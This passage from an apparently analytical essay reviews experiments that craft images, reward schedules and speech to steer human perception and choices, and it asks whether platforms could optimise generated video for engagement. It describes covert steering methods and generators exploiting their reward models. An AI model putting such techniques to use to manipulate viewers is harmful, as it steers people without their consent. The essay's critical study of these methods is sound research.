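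These experiments measure what people do, unlike the brain recordings. In the image experiments, the researchers could not compute a gradient for a person, so they crafted the images against artificial neural networks and hoped the effect would carry over to people.

### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018), 38 people sorted pictures into two classes, such as cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. To push a cat toward "dog", the researchers altered the picture to lower the loss for "dog" on ten networks at once, changing each brightness value by at most 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. They put a layer in front of each network to blur the outer parts of the picture, as the eye does.

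Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random pattern. People make some mistakes at that speed even on unaltered pictures, so a small effect shows up in their error rate. The short exposure also leaves little time for feedback between brain areas, a kind of processing these networks lack.

People made more mistakes on the crafted pictures than on unaltered ones. Since any alteration can make a picture harder to see, the researchers also tested pictures with the same change added upside down. The flipped change was just as large but had almost no effect on networks. People still made more mistakes with the upright change than with the flipped one, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment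 with the same design and number of participants, and puts the extra errors at 4 to 9 percentage points.

Elsayed and colleagues also showed people images that belonged to neither class, such as an aeroplane changed toward "dog", and let them answer only "cat" or "dog". In all three groups, people chose the targeted class more than half the time. Poor visibility can't explain this preference, because both answers were wrong. The bias was significant when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

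People with no time limit generally recognised the original object. These pictures therefore count as adversarial examples for people, because a viewer who misjudges them would generally get them right with more time to look carefully.

### Tiny changes with no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 brightness levels. In three experiments, each with about 390 people, participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side until they chose one. Both versions showed the same object, so participants couldn't choose based on the object itself.

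In one of these experiments, the researchers might change one copy of an omelette picture toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials they asked participants which copy looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Someone who just picked the less distorted copy would give the same answer to both questions. The participants' answers shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted.

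With changes of 2 levels, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. A network not used to craft the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all four sizes of change, people averaged about 56%. Even with changes of 16 levels, they made few mistakes when naming the object in a single picture.

A tiny change to an image can influence people's choices when they have no other reason to prefer one option, but it rarely changes what they think they are looking at. If a million otherwise indifferent people each chose between two thumbnails, a 52% preference would give one 40,000 more clicks. Real viewers are seldom indifferent, because they care what the video is about.

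Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could reliably predict the labels machines gave to a wide range of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and varied greatly from person to person and from image to image. They thought participants were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance.

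Veerabadran and colleagues swapped the question, but participants could still have guessed from small visual differences. For example, someone may pick the omelette with slightly more fur-like edges without seeing anything cat-like in it. Outside a laboratory, nobody asks which omelette looks more like a cat, so people may never make that guess.

### Why a surrogate closer to human vision works better

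The largest effects on perception come from Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They crafted pictures with four versions of ResNet-50, one standard and three hardened to different degrees by adversarial training. The 119 online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes, such as dog, frog and crab.

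The researchers limited the overall length of the change to 30, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. Two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 doesn't stop people recognising an object. A change of this length, spread evenly over the picture, comes to about 20 levels out of 255, which is smaller than the limit Elsayed and colleagues used. However, the search here could concentrate the change in a few places.

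Changes built with the standard network had almost no effect on people. With the best hardened network, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class. When the researchers aimed for a particular class, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. The method also worked on everyday photographs from the internet and social media, at a rate of 55%. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the changes disrupted recognition.

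The linear model helps explain the difference between the networks. A change built for a surrogate affects a person only in proportion to the correlation between the surrogate's weights on the brightness values and the person's. In 150,528 dimensions, two unrelated sets of weights typically have a correlation of about 1/388. A surrogate that relies on patterns people ignore will therefore produce changes that have almost no effect on people, even if the surrogate responds strongly to those changes.

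Adversarial training removes much of this reliance, because the network learns to disregard misleading fine patterns. To change its answer, an attacker has to alter larger features, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of fur, which people also use. Image changes that follow the gradient of a network trained this way therefore tend to produce something that people can recognise.

More hardening does not always make a network better for crafting changes that influence people. For a given amount of change, the network trained against changes of length 3 produced larger effects on people than those trained against lengths of 1 or 10. Hardened networks also still respond somewhat differently from people. Changes typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted a second hardened network, and the earlier BigGAN search found many pictures on which hardened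 networks and people disagree.

Veerabadran and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared a convolutional network, which processes a picture in small neighbourhoods, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts directly. People shown a picture from each more often judged the self-attention network's picture to be closer to the target class. That network relied somewhat more on shape, and the changes it produced in pictures tended to follow the edges of objects. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that their blurring layer and their use of ten networks also helped, but they explored this with only one example picture.

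Gaziv and colleagues used no data from participants to build the pictures, so crafting can affect people without any feedback from them. But the crafting depended on ImageNet's labels, which already record how people classify a very large number of photographs. No such standard labels exist for how long a particular person will want to watch something.

It may be possible to match a surrogate more closely to an individual. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes a method for making pictures that people disagree about, by placing them at the boundary between two of a network's classes. The paper also uses a limited amount of behavioural data to align the variation in networks' answers with the variation between people, and argues that this is a feasible way to model individual differences.

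The 60% result may not be an error. If most people see a cat, the picture may have become a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues raised this problem and concluded that any attempt to fool people who have unlimited time to look would need a better standard of truth than people's own labels. The same problem arises with an edited video clip that more viewers watch to the end.

### Steering choices with a model of the chooser

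Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, aimed at decisions instead of perception. Their method has three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a small recurrent network to predict each choice from the choices and rewards before it.
2. Freeze this network and use reinforcement learning to train a second one, the adversary, to steer its choices.
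3. Let the adversary run the task for new participants. In two of the three tasks, the first network follows each person's choices, so that the adversary can estimate what they will do next.

The first network is a surrogate model. The adversary needed hundreds of thousands of training steps, so training it directly on people would have taken far too long.

In the simplest task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if the chosen square carried a reward. The adversary had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and it arranged them to steer people towards one target square. The 157 new participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The surrogate, trained on data from 484 earlier participants, chose it 76.4% of the time.

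The adversary did this by rewarding the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and the other square when the person would probably not see the reward. For example, someone who tried the other square and won nothing would often switch back on the next trial, so the adversary put a reward on the other square on that trial.

The match between surrogate and person mattered here too. An adversary trained against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, reached only 58.1% against the surrogate trained on people, and the adversary made for people reached only 55.2% against Q-learning. *Attractor Inversion* explains such steering with an even smaller network of four units. In its analysis, the adversary reverses the preference to which the model returns when no rewards arrive, rather than winning each trial separately. The paper also proposes a way to audit reward schedules for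 covert steering.

In another task, people had to press a key when they saw a common signal, such as an orange circle, and hold back when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The adversary controlled only when the rare signals appeared, and it didn't adapt to individuals. The 139 participants who faced it made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary put more of the rare signals near the end, where people made more mistakes, but spread them out enough that people didn't stay on guard.

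The last task was a trust game of ten rounds. In each round, the participant received 20 units and could send some to the adversary. The amount sent tripled, and the adversary decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then less, and nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random. Another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the difference between them.

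These results are often more relevant to recommenders than to generators. In the key-pressing task, the adversary only chose the order of two existing pictures. In the task with two squares, it chose on each trial whether to reward the left square, the right one, both or neither. A ranked feed also chooses what comes next from existing items and reacts to what the viewer has just done, so it could in principle use similar tactics.

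A search can cover a very large number of sequences even when each item comes from a short list. There are about 2.4 × 10²³ ways to place 25 rewards among 100 trials for just one of the squares. A sequence of videos likewise has many features that can each contribute a little to the outcome, even if the platform made none of the videos.

### Speech that people already mishear

Guan and Valiant (2019), in *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, asked how much ordinary speech can be made to sound like something else. They used the McGurk effect, in which a speaker's lip movements change what a listener hears. They paired unaltered audio with a video of the speaker saying something slightly different.

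The researchers first tested pairs of sounds on ten people to find consonants that a misleading video could make them mishear. Of 200 words drawn from novels in proportion to how common they are, 147 contained such a consonant. Twenty new participants misheard 24.8% of these words with the misleading video and 10.0% with the audio alone. The researchers then picked sentences from *Little Women* that they expected people to mishear, and tested them on more than a thousand people online. The error rate rose from 13.4% with the original video to 32.8% with the misleading one. One listener heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates".

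The misleading video raised the error rate by more than 10 percentage points for 23 of the sentences. That is 8% or 12% of the sample, depending on whether it contained 300 or 200 sentences; the paper gives both figures. Either way, a meaningful share of everyday speech is vulnerable, although the researchers had to make a new video for each sentence.

Guan and Valiant also trained a simple model to predict a word's vulnerability from the positions of its consonants. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the measured effect on words it wasn't trained on. Someone who wanted to disrupt an announcement could use such a surrogate to find its most vulnerable words without testing them all on listeners, so surrogates can help with selecting inputs as well as crafting them.

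A smaller experiment relied more on selection. In 2018, a recording of the word "Laurel" became famous because about half of listeners heard "Yanny" or something similar. To find more examples, the researchers examined 5,000 synthesised words, kept the 50 whose sound patterns were most like that of "Laurel", and chose the best five by ear. They also altered the clips by slowing them and damping some frequencies. Of fifteen listeners, five heard one clip correctly as "worlds", four heard "yikes" or something close to it, and six heard "nights" or "lights".

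The researchers doubted that they could do this with most words, but someone selecting content needs only a few very good items. The original "Laurel" recording is an even clearer example of selection. It became known because people noticed how ambiguous it was and shared it.

### The missing comparison with picked inputs

The table lists what each team compared its inputs with.

| Study | Result | Comparison |
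|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 4 to 9 points more errors, in the matching 2023 experiment | The same change upside down |
| Veerabadran and colleagues | 52% choose the predicted picture at 2 levels | Chance, 50%, with a second altered copy of the picture |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 60% report the target class | Chance, 11%, and blends with photographs of the target |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, two squares | 70% choose the target | Equal choice, 50% |
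| Dezfouli and colleagues, key pressing | 11.7 errors | Random order, 9.5 errors |
| Guan and Valiant, words | 24.8% misheard | Audio alone, 10.0% |

These comparisons are good for showing that an effect is real, but none uses the strongest existing item from a large pool. Gaziv and colleagues came closest by blending each picture with randomly chosen photographs of the target class, up to the same limit on the overall change. The blends had no effect beyond the baseline, which isn't surprising, because a change of length 30 covers only about a quarter of the distance between two typical photographs.

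Crafting is impressive in these experiments because the researchers had to start from a given picture and change it only a little. Without that limit, selecting a picture would easily work better than altering one. An experimenter who wants people to report a cat can show them an ordinary photograph of a cat, and nearly everyone will. A recommender doesn't have that limit, because it can show a different item.

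It would be easy to test picking fairly in the reward and key-pressing tasks. The researchers could generate a million random schedules, run each on the surrogate, and give new participants the one that worked best. This might well recover much of the gain of 2.2 errors in the key-pressing task, where the adversary didn't respond to individuals. The adversary would probably keep a larger lead in the task with two squares, because a fixed schedule couldn't react to what each person did.

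Elsayed and colleagues speculated that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues agreed that this would be worrying, but left open whether crafted changes can affect such impressions. In a test closer to the argument about feeds, researchers would fit a model to people's ratings of pictures, craft new pictures that the model rates highly, and mix them with the top-rated photographs from a very large archive. They could then let people move on whenever they liked and measure how long people looked at each picture.

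## What can a content generator learn about its viewers?

A platform can compute how each weight in a video generator affects each pixel, but not how each pixel affects a viewer. Karpathy claims that gradient descent can optimise generated video for engagement, which would require computing both. Without a gradient from the viewer, a platform can learn from measured responses, train a surrogate model of its viewers, or optimise clips against a model of something related, such as brain activity, and hope that the effect carries over. A large platform has enough views in total to learn what keeps people watching in general. From one person's views, it can learn only fairly strong preferences, unless it combines them with data from similar people.

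### Where the gradient stops

Let *x* be a clip, θ the generator's weights and *r* the number of seconds that someone watches. The effect of the weights on watch time is then

∂*r*/∂θ = (∂*r*/∂*x*) · (∂*x*/∂θ)

The platform has white-box access to its generator, a neural network, so engineers can calculate ∂*x*/∂θ, which describes how the clip changes with the weights. The other term, ∂*r*/∂*x*, describes how watch time changes with each brightness value in the clip. It has about 300 million entries for five seconds of video at 1,184 by 704 pixels and 24 frames a second. The platform has only black-box access to its viewers, so nobody can get these entries by inspecting a viewer.

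A viewer is also a much less convenient black box than a classifier. A classifier returns a probability for every label and gives the same answer each time, while a viewer provides only a single number, such as 11 seconds of watch time. That number may have nothing to do with the clip, since the viewer may have stopped watching because their bus arrived. The platform can't repeat the measurement either, because the clip is no longer new to that person. In *Recommendation as Generation*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an advertising system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, and call real user feedback "sparse and delayed".

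### Learning from measured responses alone

Reinforcement learning doesn't need the missing term. The generator makes many clips, the platform measures how long people watch them, and an update to the weights makes clips like the well-watched ones more probable. This update, the policy gradient, is

∇*J* = E[(*r* − *b*) · ∇ ln *p*(*x* | *c*)]

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the generator's weights. The other terms are:

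- *J* is the average response to the generator's clips, which the platform wants to raise.
- *p*(*x* | *c*) is the probability that the generator makes clip *x* when it receives *c*, a prompt or some data about the viewer.
- ∇ ln *p*(*x* | *c*) is the direction in which to move the weights to make that clip more probable.
- *r* is the measured response to the clip, such as seconds watched.
- *b* is a baseline, usually the average response. Clips that do worse than *b* become less probable.
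- E is the average over the clips that the generator makes.

The viewer affects the update only through the number *r*, so it doesn't matter how *r* depends on the pixels. The formula comes from writing *J* as the sum of *p* times *r* over all possible clips and using the fact that the gradient of *p* is *p* times the gradient of ln *p*.

Suppose a generator has a single weight θ and makes a fast-cut clip with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and a slow one otherwise. At θ = 0, both are equally likely. People watch fast clips for 12 seconds on average and slow ones for 8, so the average watch time *b* is 10. The gradient of ln *p* is 0.5 for a fast clip and −0.5 for a slow one. An average fast clip therefore contributes (12 − 10) × 0.5 = 1 to the update, and an average slow clip contributes (8 − 10) × (−0.5) = 1. Both contributions raise θ. With a step size of 0.1, θ becomes 0.1 and 52.5% of the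 next clips are fast.

Individual views vary widely around these averages. If watch times have a standard deviation of 15 seconds, many people will leave a fast clip after one second, and each of those views contributes −4.5, pushing θ the wrong way. Even though people watch fast clips 50% longer than slow ones on average, it takes about 225 views for the average update to be two standard errors above zero.

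Most picture and video generators start from random noise and remove it in steps. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied the policy gradient to such an image generator, in a method called DDPO. DDPO treats each step as an action and scores the finished picture (*Using Multimodal Foundation Models and Clustering for Improved Style Ambiguity Loss*, 2024). *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) describes the method as essentially an algorithm from 1992.

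Cheng and colleagues use a version of the same update at Kuaishou. They compare several candidates made from the same input, and replace *r* − *b* with how many standard deviations each candidate's reward is above or below the group's average. Candidates lose points if their quality or their fit to the user's predicted interests falls below a threshold. Because real responses are sparse, the reward also includes engagement predicted by the company's ranking models. The update changes the weights of language models that plan the video and call other software to produce it, so no gradient passes through the pixels.

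### Differentiating through a surrogate

A surrogate model of engagement is usually a neural network, so it has a gradient. If *r̂* is its prediction, engineers can calculate ∂*r̂*/∂*x* and use it in place of the missing term. For each clip, this gives the direction in which to change all 300 million brightness values to raise predicted engagement, without anyone having to watch the clip. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* did this for images with a method called DRaFT. According to *InstructVideo* (2023), applying the direct approach to video can take a great deal of computation and may make the generator forget what it had learned.

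The optimiser may also find content that the surrogate scores highly but the viewer doesn't like. The procedure closely resembles projected gradient descent against a classifier, and it finds the surrogate's mistakes just as efficiently.

Suppose a surrogate predicts engagement as *t* + 3*g*, where *t* is a clip's tempo and *g* is the fine grain in its picture, while real people respond as *t* − 0.5*g*. Across human-made clips, tempo has a standard deviation of 1 and grain has one of only 0.01, so the predictions correlate above 0.999 with the real responses. But the surrogate's gradient is three times as large for grain as for tempo. If an optimiser moves a clip 10 units along that gradient, tempo rises by 3.2 and grain by 9.5. The predicted response goes up by 31.6, while the real one goes down by 1.6. A recommender with the same surrogate would rank human-made clips almost perfectly, because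 none of them has enough grain for the error to matter.

A policy gradient that takes its rewards from this surrogate could also lead the generator to make grainy clips. It would probably take longer, because it learns only from clips that the generator already makes occasionally. If the rewards came from real viewers, grainy clips would get low rewards and become rarer.

Image generators have failed in a similar way. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that DRaFT and a similar method often produced over-detailed images with high-frequency noise, and attributed this to the methods' direct access to the reward model's gradients. People preferred images from the paper's own policy-gradient method, though its developers set up the comparison and were not neutral.

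*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports similar failures in video. A generator tuned on PickScore, a model of which images people prefer, soon became far worse than it had been before tuning. With VideoAlign, a reward model for video, it improved at first and then gradually declined. The paper's own method also differentiates through a model, but that model is a general video-understanding model with frozen weights, and it gives feedback on several aspects of a clip instead of one score. With this method, the generator stayed better than the original throughout training. So differentiating through a model doesn't always make the generator worse, and a narrow surrogate seems to be a large part of the problem.

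A generator trained with policy gradients can also exploit its reward model. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", a generator trained with DDPO on one reward model began to score worse on another within 25,000 scored images, though *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes the effect as not severe.

*SHIFT* (2026) considers the risk especially severe in video because it has many dimensions and little supervision. The remedies it lists include penalizing large changes to the generator and alternating updates of the generator and the reward model. *CoRe* (2026) similarly retrains its reward model alongside a video generator. A platform that retrained an engagement surrogate this way would have to keep showing new clips to real viewers, so the surrogate would reduce the need for real views but not eliminate it.

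### Predicting engagement, memory and brain responses

Most of these reward models score how a picture or clip looks and whether it fits the prompt, which is different from predicting engagement. *Engagement Prediction of Short Videos with Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that models built to rate video quality predicted engagement poorly. A general model that takes in pictures and text did slightly better than an earlier system with features chosen to predict engagement. Adding sound, more frames and more training data seemed to help.

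*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) uses a language model to predict whether a particular user will like, share, save or dislike a video, and what comment they might leave. The model's prompt includes a warning that people who enjoy a video often don't press "like", and that many comments express sympathy or politeness. A model that predicted these signals perfectly would therefore still sometimes misjudge a user's interest in a video.

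Models of the brain could in principle supply predictions without any platform data. Sahu and Pandey (2026) tested this in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, using TRIBE, a model that predicts fMRI responses to video. They ran it on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and compared the overall strength of the predicted response in each second with YouTube's graph of the most replayed moments. After they allowed for general trends over the course of a video, the correlation was 0.058, which was not significantly different from zero or from the correlation of 0.04 for loudness. The data make a correlation above about 0.14 unlikely.

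A model trained to predict replays from TRIBE's output seemed to do much better, with a correlation of 0.47. But the average replay curve of the other videos did equally well without any brain predictions. The trained model had learned when people tend to replay videos in general, such as near the opening, and nothing about the particular video. Sahu and Pandey suggest that TRIBE averages away differences between people that would help predict behaviour. Its output also leaves out the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain structure involved in reward. Measured activity there has helped forecast popularity in earlier work.

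Dang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Remembering*, had more success with a later version of TRIBE and a different target, memory. They fitted a weighted sum of the predicted activity in each brain region to data on how well people remembered videos. On videos kept out of the fitting, the sum had a rank correlation of 0.64 with people's memory. A language model then writes a prompt, a generator makes a five-second clip from it, and the surrogate scores the clip and identifies which regions contributed. The language model revises the prompt, and after 20 rounds the system keeps the best clip.

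Feedback raised the surrogate's score from 0.759 for the plain generator to 0.908, a larger gain than best-of-*n* sampling achieved with the same number of independent clips. The score from a separate memory model, which was not used in the search, rose much less, from 0.847 to 0.871. The two scales may not be comparable, but some of the gain was probably specific to the surrogate.

The researchers then tested 30 people, who recognised 85.0% of the system's clips when they saw them again, and 77.1% of clips from Seedance-2.5, a commercial generator instructed to make its videos memorable. This is good evidence that content built against a surrogate can affect people, but the clips came from two different generators, which may explain part of the difference. Comparing the system's clips with unoptimised clips from the same generator would have avoided this problem. The test also measured only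 whether people remembered the clips, not whether they wanted to keep watching them.

*NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) searched for videos that strongly activate a chosen brain region, again according to a model. The researchers built prompts from lists of options for features such as subject, lighting and movement, and used a genetic algorithm to combine the successful ones. With about 600 evaluations per search, the predicted responses matched or exceeded strong responses to natural videos. A gradient-based method developed for still images failed to produce meaningful videos, and its clips scored below the average natural video. The researchers have not yet shown their videos to people in a scanner.

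Cheng et al., Dang et al. and Tang et al. all adjust prompts or plans without backpropagating through the pixels. This is closer to Karpathy's more modest suggestion, that rewording prompts may be a strong enough optimiser, than to gradient descent on engagement.

### How many views it takes

Suppose a platform shows one version of a clip to *n* viewers and another version to *n* others, to find out whether average watch time differs by Δ. If watch times have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, Δ has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

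*n* ≈ 16(σ/Δ)²

Watch times vary widely because people skip some clips immediately and replay others. If σ is 1.5 times the average and Δ is 2% of the average, then σ/Δ is 75 and *n* is 90,000, so the two groups together need 180,000 views.

YouTube Shorts averages 200 billion views a day, according to YouTube's *From the CEO* (2026), enough for about 1.1 million such tests. Platforms also look for much smaller effects. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that a new ranking model raised watch time by 0.11% in a month-long test with tens of millions of daily users per group. Assuming the same spread of watch times, the formula shows that detecting an effect of that size would take about 30 million views per group.

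One person supplies very few views by comparison. Advanced Television's *YouTube worth $40bn to advertisers but growth decelerating* (2026) reports nearly 2.6 billion monthly YouTube users, so the average is about 77 Shorts per user per day. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (2023), the median participant watched about 90 videos a day. The 100 regular TikTok users in *SILC* (2026) averaged 332 a day. Even at that rate, one person would need about 18 months to supply 180,000 views.

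The table shows the smallest difference a test could reliably detect, calculated with the same formula and with views split equally between two versions.

| Source of feedback | Views | Smallest detectable difference in watch time |
|---|---|---|
| One regular user, one day | 332 | 47% |
| The same user, 30 days | about 10,000 | 8.5% |
| A typical six-month history in *SILC* | 46,600 | 4% |
| A thousand people at 90 views each, one day | 90,000 | 2.8% |
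| All YouTube Shorts, one day | 200 billion | 0.002% |

These figures are rough. One person's watch times may vary less than a whole population's, which would make the test easier, but moods and earlier clips also affect what someone watches next. Large preferences show up quickly. A platform can tell within a day that someone loves football and skips cookery, and a recommender can use that information just as well as a generator can. The platform needs much longer to learn whether the same person watches slightly longer when the narrator has a deeper voice.

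### Most people or one person

A generator doesn't need a separate test for each feature. It can vary many features at once and estimate all their effects from the same views. Take the linear model again, with 100 features that together explain 1% of the variation in watch time. If the generator varies them at random for *n* views, its estimate of a viewer's weights has a correlation of roughly

1/√(1 + 10,000/*n*)

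with the true weights. For a person who watches 332 clips a day, this is 0.18 after one day, 0.7 after a month and about 0.9 after six months. The score of a clip built from the estimate falls short of the best possible score by the same factor. With a day's views from the whole platform, the estimate for the average viewer is almost exact.

The average is more useful when people are more similar. If someone's weights have a correlation of 0.8 with the average viewer's, a clip built for the average viewer gets 80% of the best possible score from that person. A clip based only on the person's own data does better after about 18,000 views, which takes nearly eight weeks at 332 views a day and more than six months at 90. If the correlation is 0.3, about 1,000 views are enough. With 1,000 features instead of 100, both view counts are ten times as high.

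A platform can also combine the two, by starting from the average and adjusting it as a person's data come in, or by pooling data from people with similar tastes. A thousand similar people who each watch 90 clips a day supply enough views for a 2% test in two days. Optimising for groups such as American girls aged 16 to 18, as Aransentin proposes, is therefore much more practical than running a separate optimiser for every user.

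Kuaishou's system pools viewers in this way, although Cheng and colleagues call its videos personalised. It translates a user's predicted interests into codes for content and style and stores finished videos under those codes, so people with the same codes can receive the same video. If no stored video matches the content, the system shows the user a video with similar codes and queues a new one. The main production stage takes about three minutes per video, which is another reason to share them.

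*NeuroVolve* (2025) fits its surrogate model to one person's brain responses and optimises images against it. But such data are expensive to collect, since each person may have to view thousands of photographs in a scanner, as in the dataset that Gu and colleagues used.

Attacks on classifiers involve a similar trade-off. A pattern that works on many photographs is usually weaker than a change tailored to one, but it needs no further queries. The closest equivalent on a platform is a stylistic habit that raises watch time across many clips, such as opening on a face. A clip that works on many people is more like a picture that fools many models, such as those Elsayed and colleagues crafted against ten networks at once. Pooled data can help a platform find both such habits and such clips.

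The search also needs many queries. The BigGAN search by Reznik and colleagues used about 11,000 pictures in a full run, and each classifier's response was exact. A platform that spent 90,000 views on each of 11,000 clips would need about a billion views, or half a percent of one day's Shorts views. It would also have to wait for people to watch each round before starting the next, so 500 rounds at one an hour would take three weeks. A single person who watched 332 clips a day would need about 8,000 years. Much of the search could use less precise measurements, which take fewer views, but one person still couldn't supply nearly enough. A search aimed at one person therefore has to run mostly on a surrogate, with the person's own views used occasionally to correct it.

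## How do posts and viewers differ from a dataset and a classifier?

In this comparison, existing posts correspond to the dataset and the viewer to the classifier. Both differ from their counterparts in ways that mostly narrow the gap between generating content and selecting it. Creators make many posts specifically to attract viewers, so the best posts are harder to beat than the best of a random collection. Viewers get bored, run out of time, respond mainly to what they notice, and care who made a clip. A generator can adapt to much of this, but a recommender often can too.

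### Creators already respond to the ranking

YouTubers often try to keep people watching and can soon see whether a video succeeded, whereas the photographers who took the pictures in ImageNet-A weren't trying to fool ResNet-50. The ranking gives some videos more views than others, creators imitate the successful ones, and the platform then ranks the new videos too. A platform that only ranks videos is therefore part of a slow closed-loop search in which people generate the videos.

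*Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) is a theoretical paper on how the ranking rule affects the pool of posts. If the algorithm shows people their favourite category regardless of quality, creators gain nothing from extra effort and quality collapses. Showing only videos above a minimum quality gives creators a reason to reach that standard.

*Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025) measured how much creators change their work when they are paid for attention. In the experiment, 146 freelance writers at a news site in Kenya were randomly assigned to be paid either a flat fee per article or by pageviews for five months. Writers paid by pageviews got three times as many pageviews per article as those paid a flat fee, and published 74% fewer articles. The share of their writing on politics was 33 percentage points higher, the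 share on local reporting was 19 points lower, and their articles were more negative.

So people found a large gain without a generator. Its size is uncertain because the paper reports that daily pageviews rose by 107%, but tripling the views per article while publishing a quarter as many articles should lower the total. Kenya also held a disputed presidential election around that time, which probably made politics an unusually good choice of topic. Pageviews also measure clicks rather than time spent reading.

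Some creators post more when their posts get more attention. In *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, researchers arranged for some Twitter users' posts to reach more people. Most of these users didn't significantly change their behaviour, but some posted much more. Srinivasan (2023) found that producers on Reddit and TikTok more than doubled their output for a month after a post went viral. The extra posts aren't necessarily better, but each one gives the ranking another candidate.

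Creators may also adapt to changes in the platform. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a platform that redesigned its thumbnails. Tests before the launch found no significant benefit, but results improved after it. Creators may have remade their thumbnails to suit the new format, or the algorithm may have given more exposure to content that already suited it.

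Among other things, creators learn how to trick people. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who compete for engagement and can invest in quality, in tricks such as clickbait, or in both. In equilibrium, content with more clickbait also tends to have higher quality. A ranked feed can therefore already hold some of its viewers' attention in ways they would not endorse.

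All this raises the baseline that generated items have to beat. In the Gaussian model, the best of a billion random items scores about 6.1, and an item built in 100 dimensions scores 10. If creators' efforts raise the average item by 2 standard deviations without changing the spread, the best of a billion scores 8.1, and the built item's lead shrinks from 3.9 to 1.9. Matching the best existing item then takes about 66 adjustable dimensions instead of 37.

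But the builder can use what creators have learned. A generator trained on popular videos will reproduce many of the creators' habits. Similarly, XDream's search did somewhat better when it started from the best photographs in the archive. The generator's loop can also run much faster than one in which a person spends days filming and editing each attempt.

### What fifteen billion videos add

YouTube doesn't publish the size of its library, so researchers estimate it by searching for random video identifiers and counting how many exist. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) estimates that there were nearly 15 billion public videos in June 2024, up from about 10 billion at the end of 2022. *TubeCensus* (2026) collected 106 million channels with an average of 46.3 videos each, or about 4.9 billion videos, which is 30% to 36% of the site by earlier estimates from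 McGrady's group. Tandon's later figure of 20 billion is plausible if growth continued.

McGrady and colleagues also drew random samples in four languages. The views were extremely uneven in all of them.

| | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median views | 38 | 39 | 37 | 34 |
| Videos with more than 10,000 views | 3.67% | 4.33% | 2.45% | 4.32% |
| Share of views going to the top 0.1% of videos | 54% | 54% | 79% | 59% |
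| Share of views going to the top 1% | 85% | 87% | 94% | 86% |

Many of the neglected videos never competed for attention. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023) mentions homework assignments, recorded Zoom meetings and three-second clips of ceremonies. According to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*, only 38% of the videos in that sample were edited at all, and under 4% had a call to action, such as a request to subscribe. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) conclude in *TubeStats and TokStats* that many people who upload to YouTube and TikTok don't seem to want a broad audience.

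The objection that creators optimise their posts therefore applies to only part of the pool, but the other posts matter little to a recommender. Roughly half a billion videos have more than 10,000 views. In the Gaussian model, cutting the pool from 15 billion videos to those half a billion lowers the top score only from about 6.5 to 6.0. Creators could plausibly raise the score by more than that by making better videos.

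A long list is much more valuable for selection when a few items are extraordinary, but the skew in view counts doesn't show that a few videos hold each viewer extraordinarily well. *Beyond Views* (Wu, Rizoiu and Xie, 2017), a study of 5.3 million YouTube videos, found large differences between view counts and how well videos held their viewers. Videos on one cooking channel averaged 159,508 views, but people watched only 18% of each. People watched more than 80% of each video on a political channel with far fewer views. The share watched can't exceed 100%, so a video with a million times the median views can't hold each viewer a million times as well.

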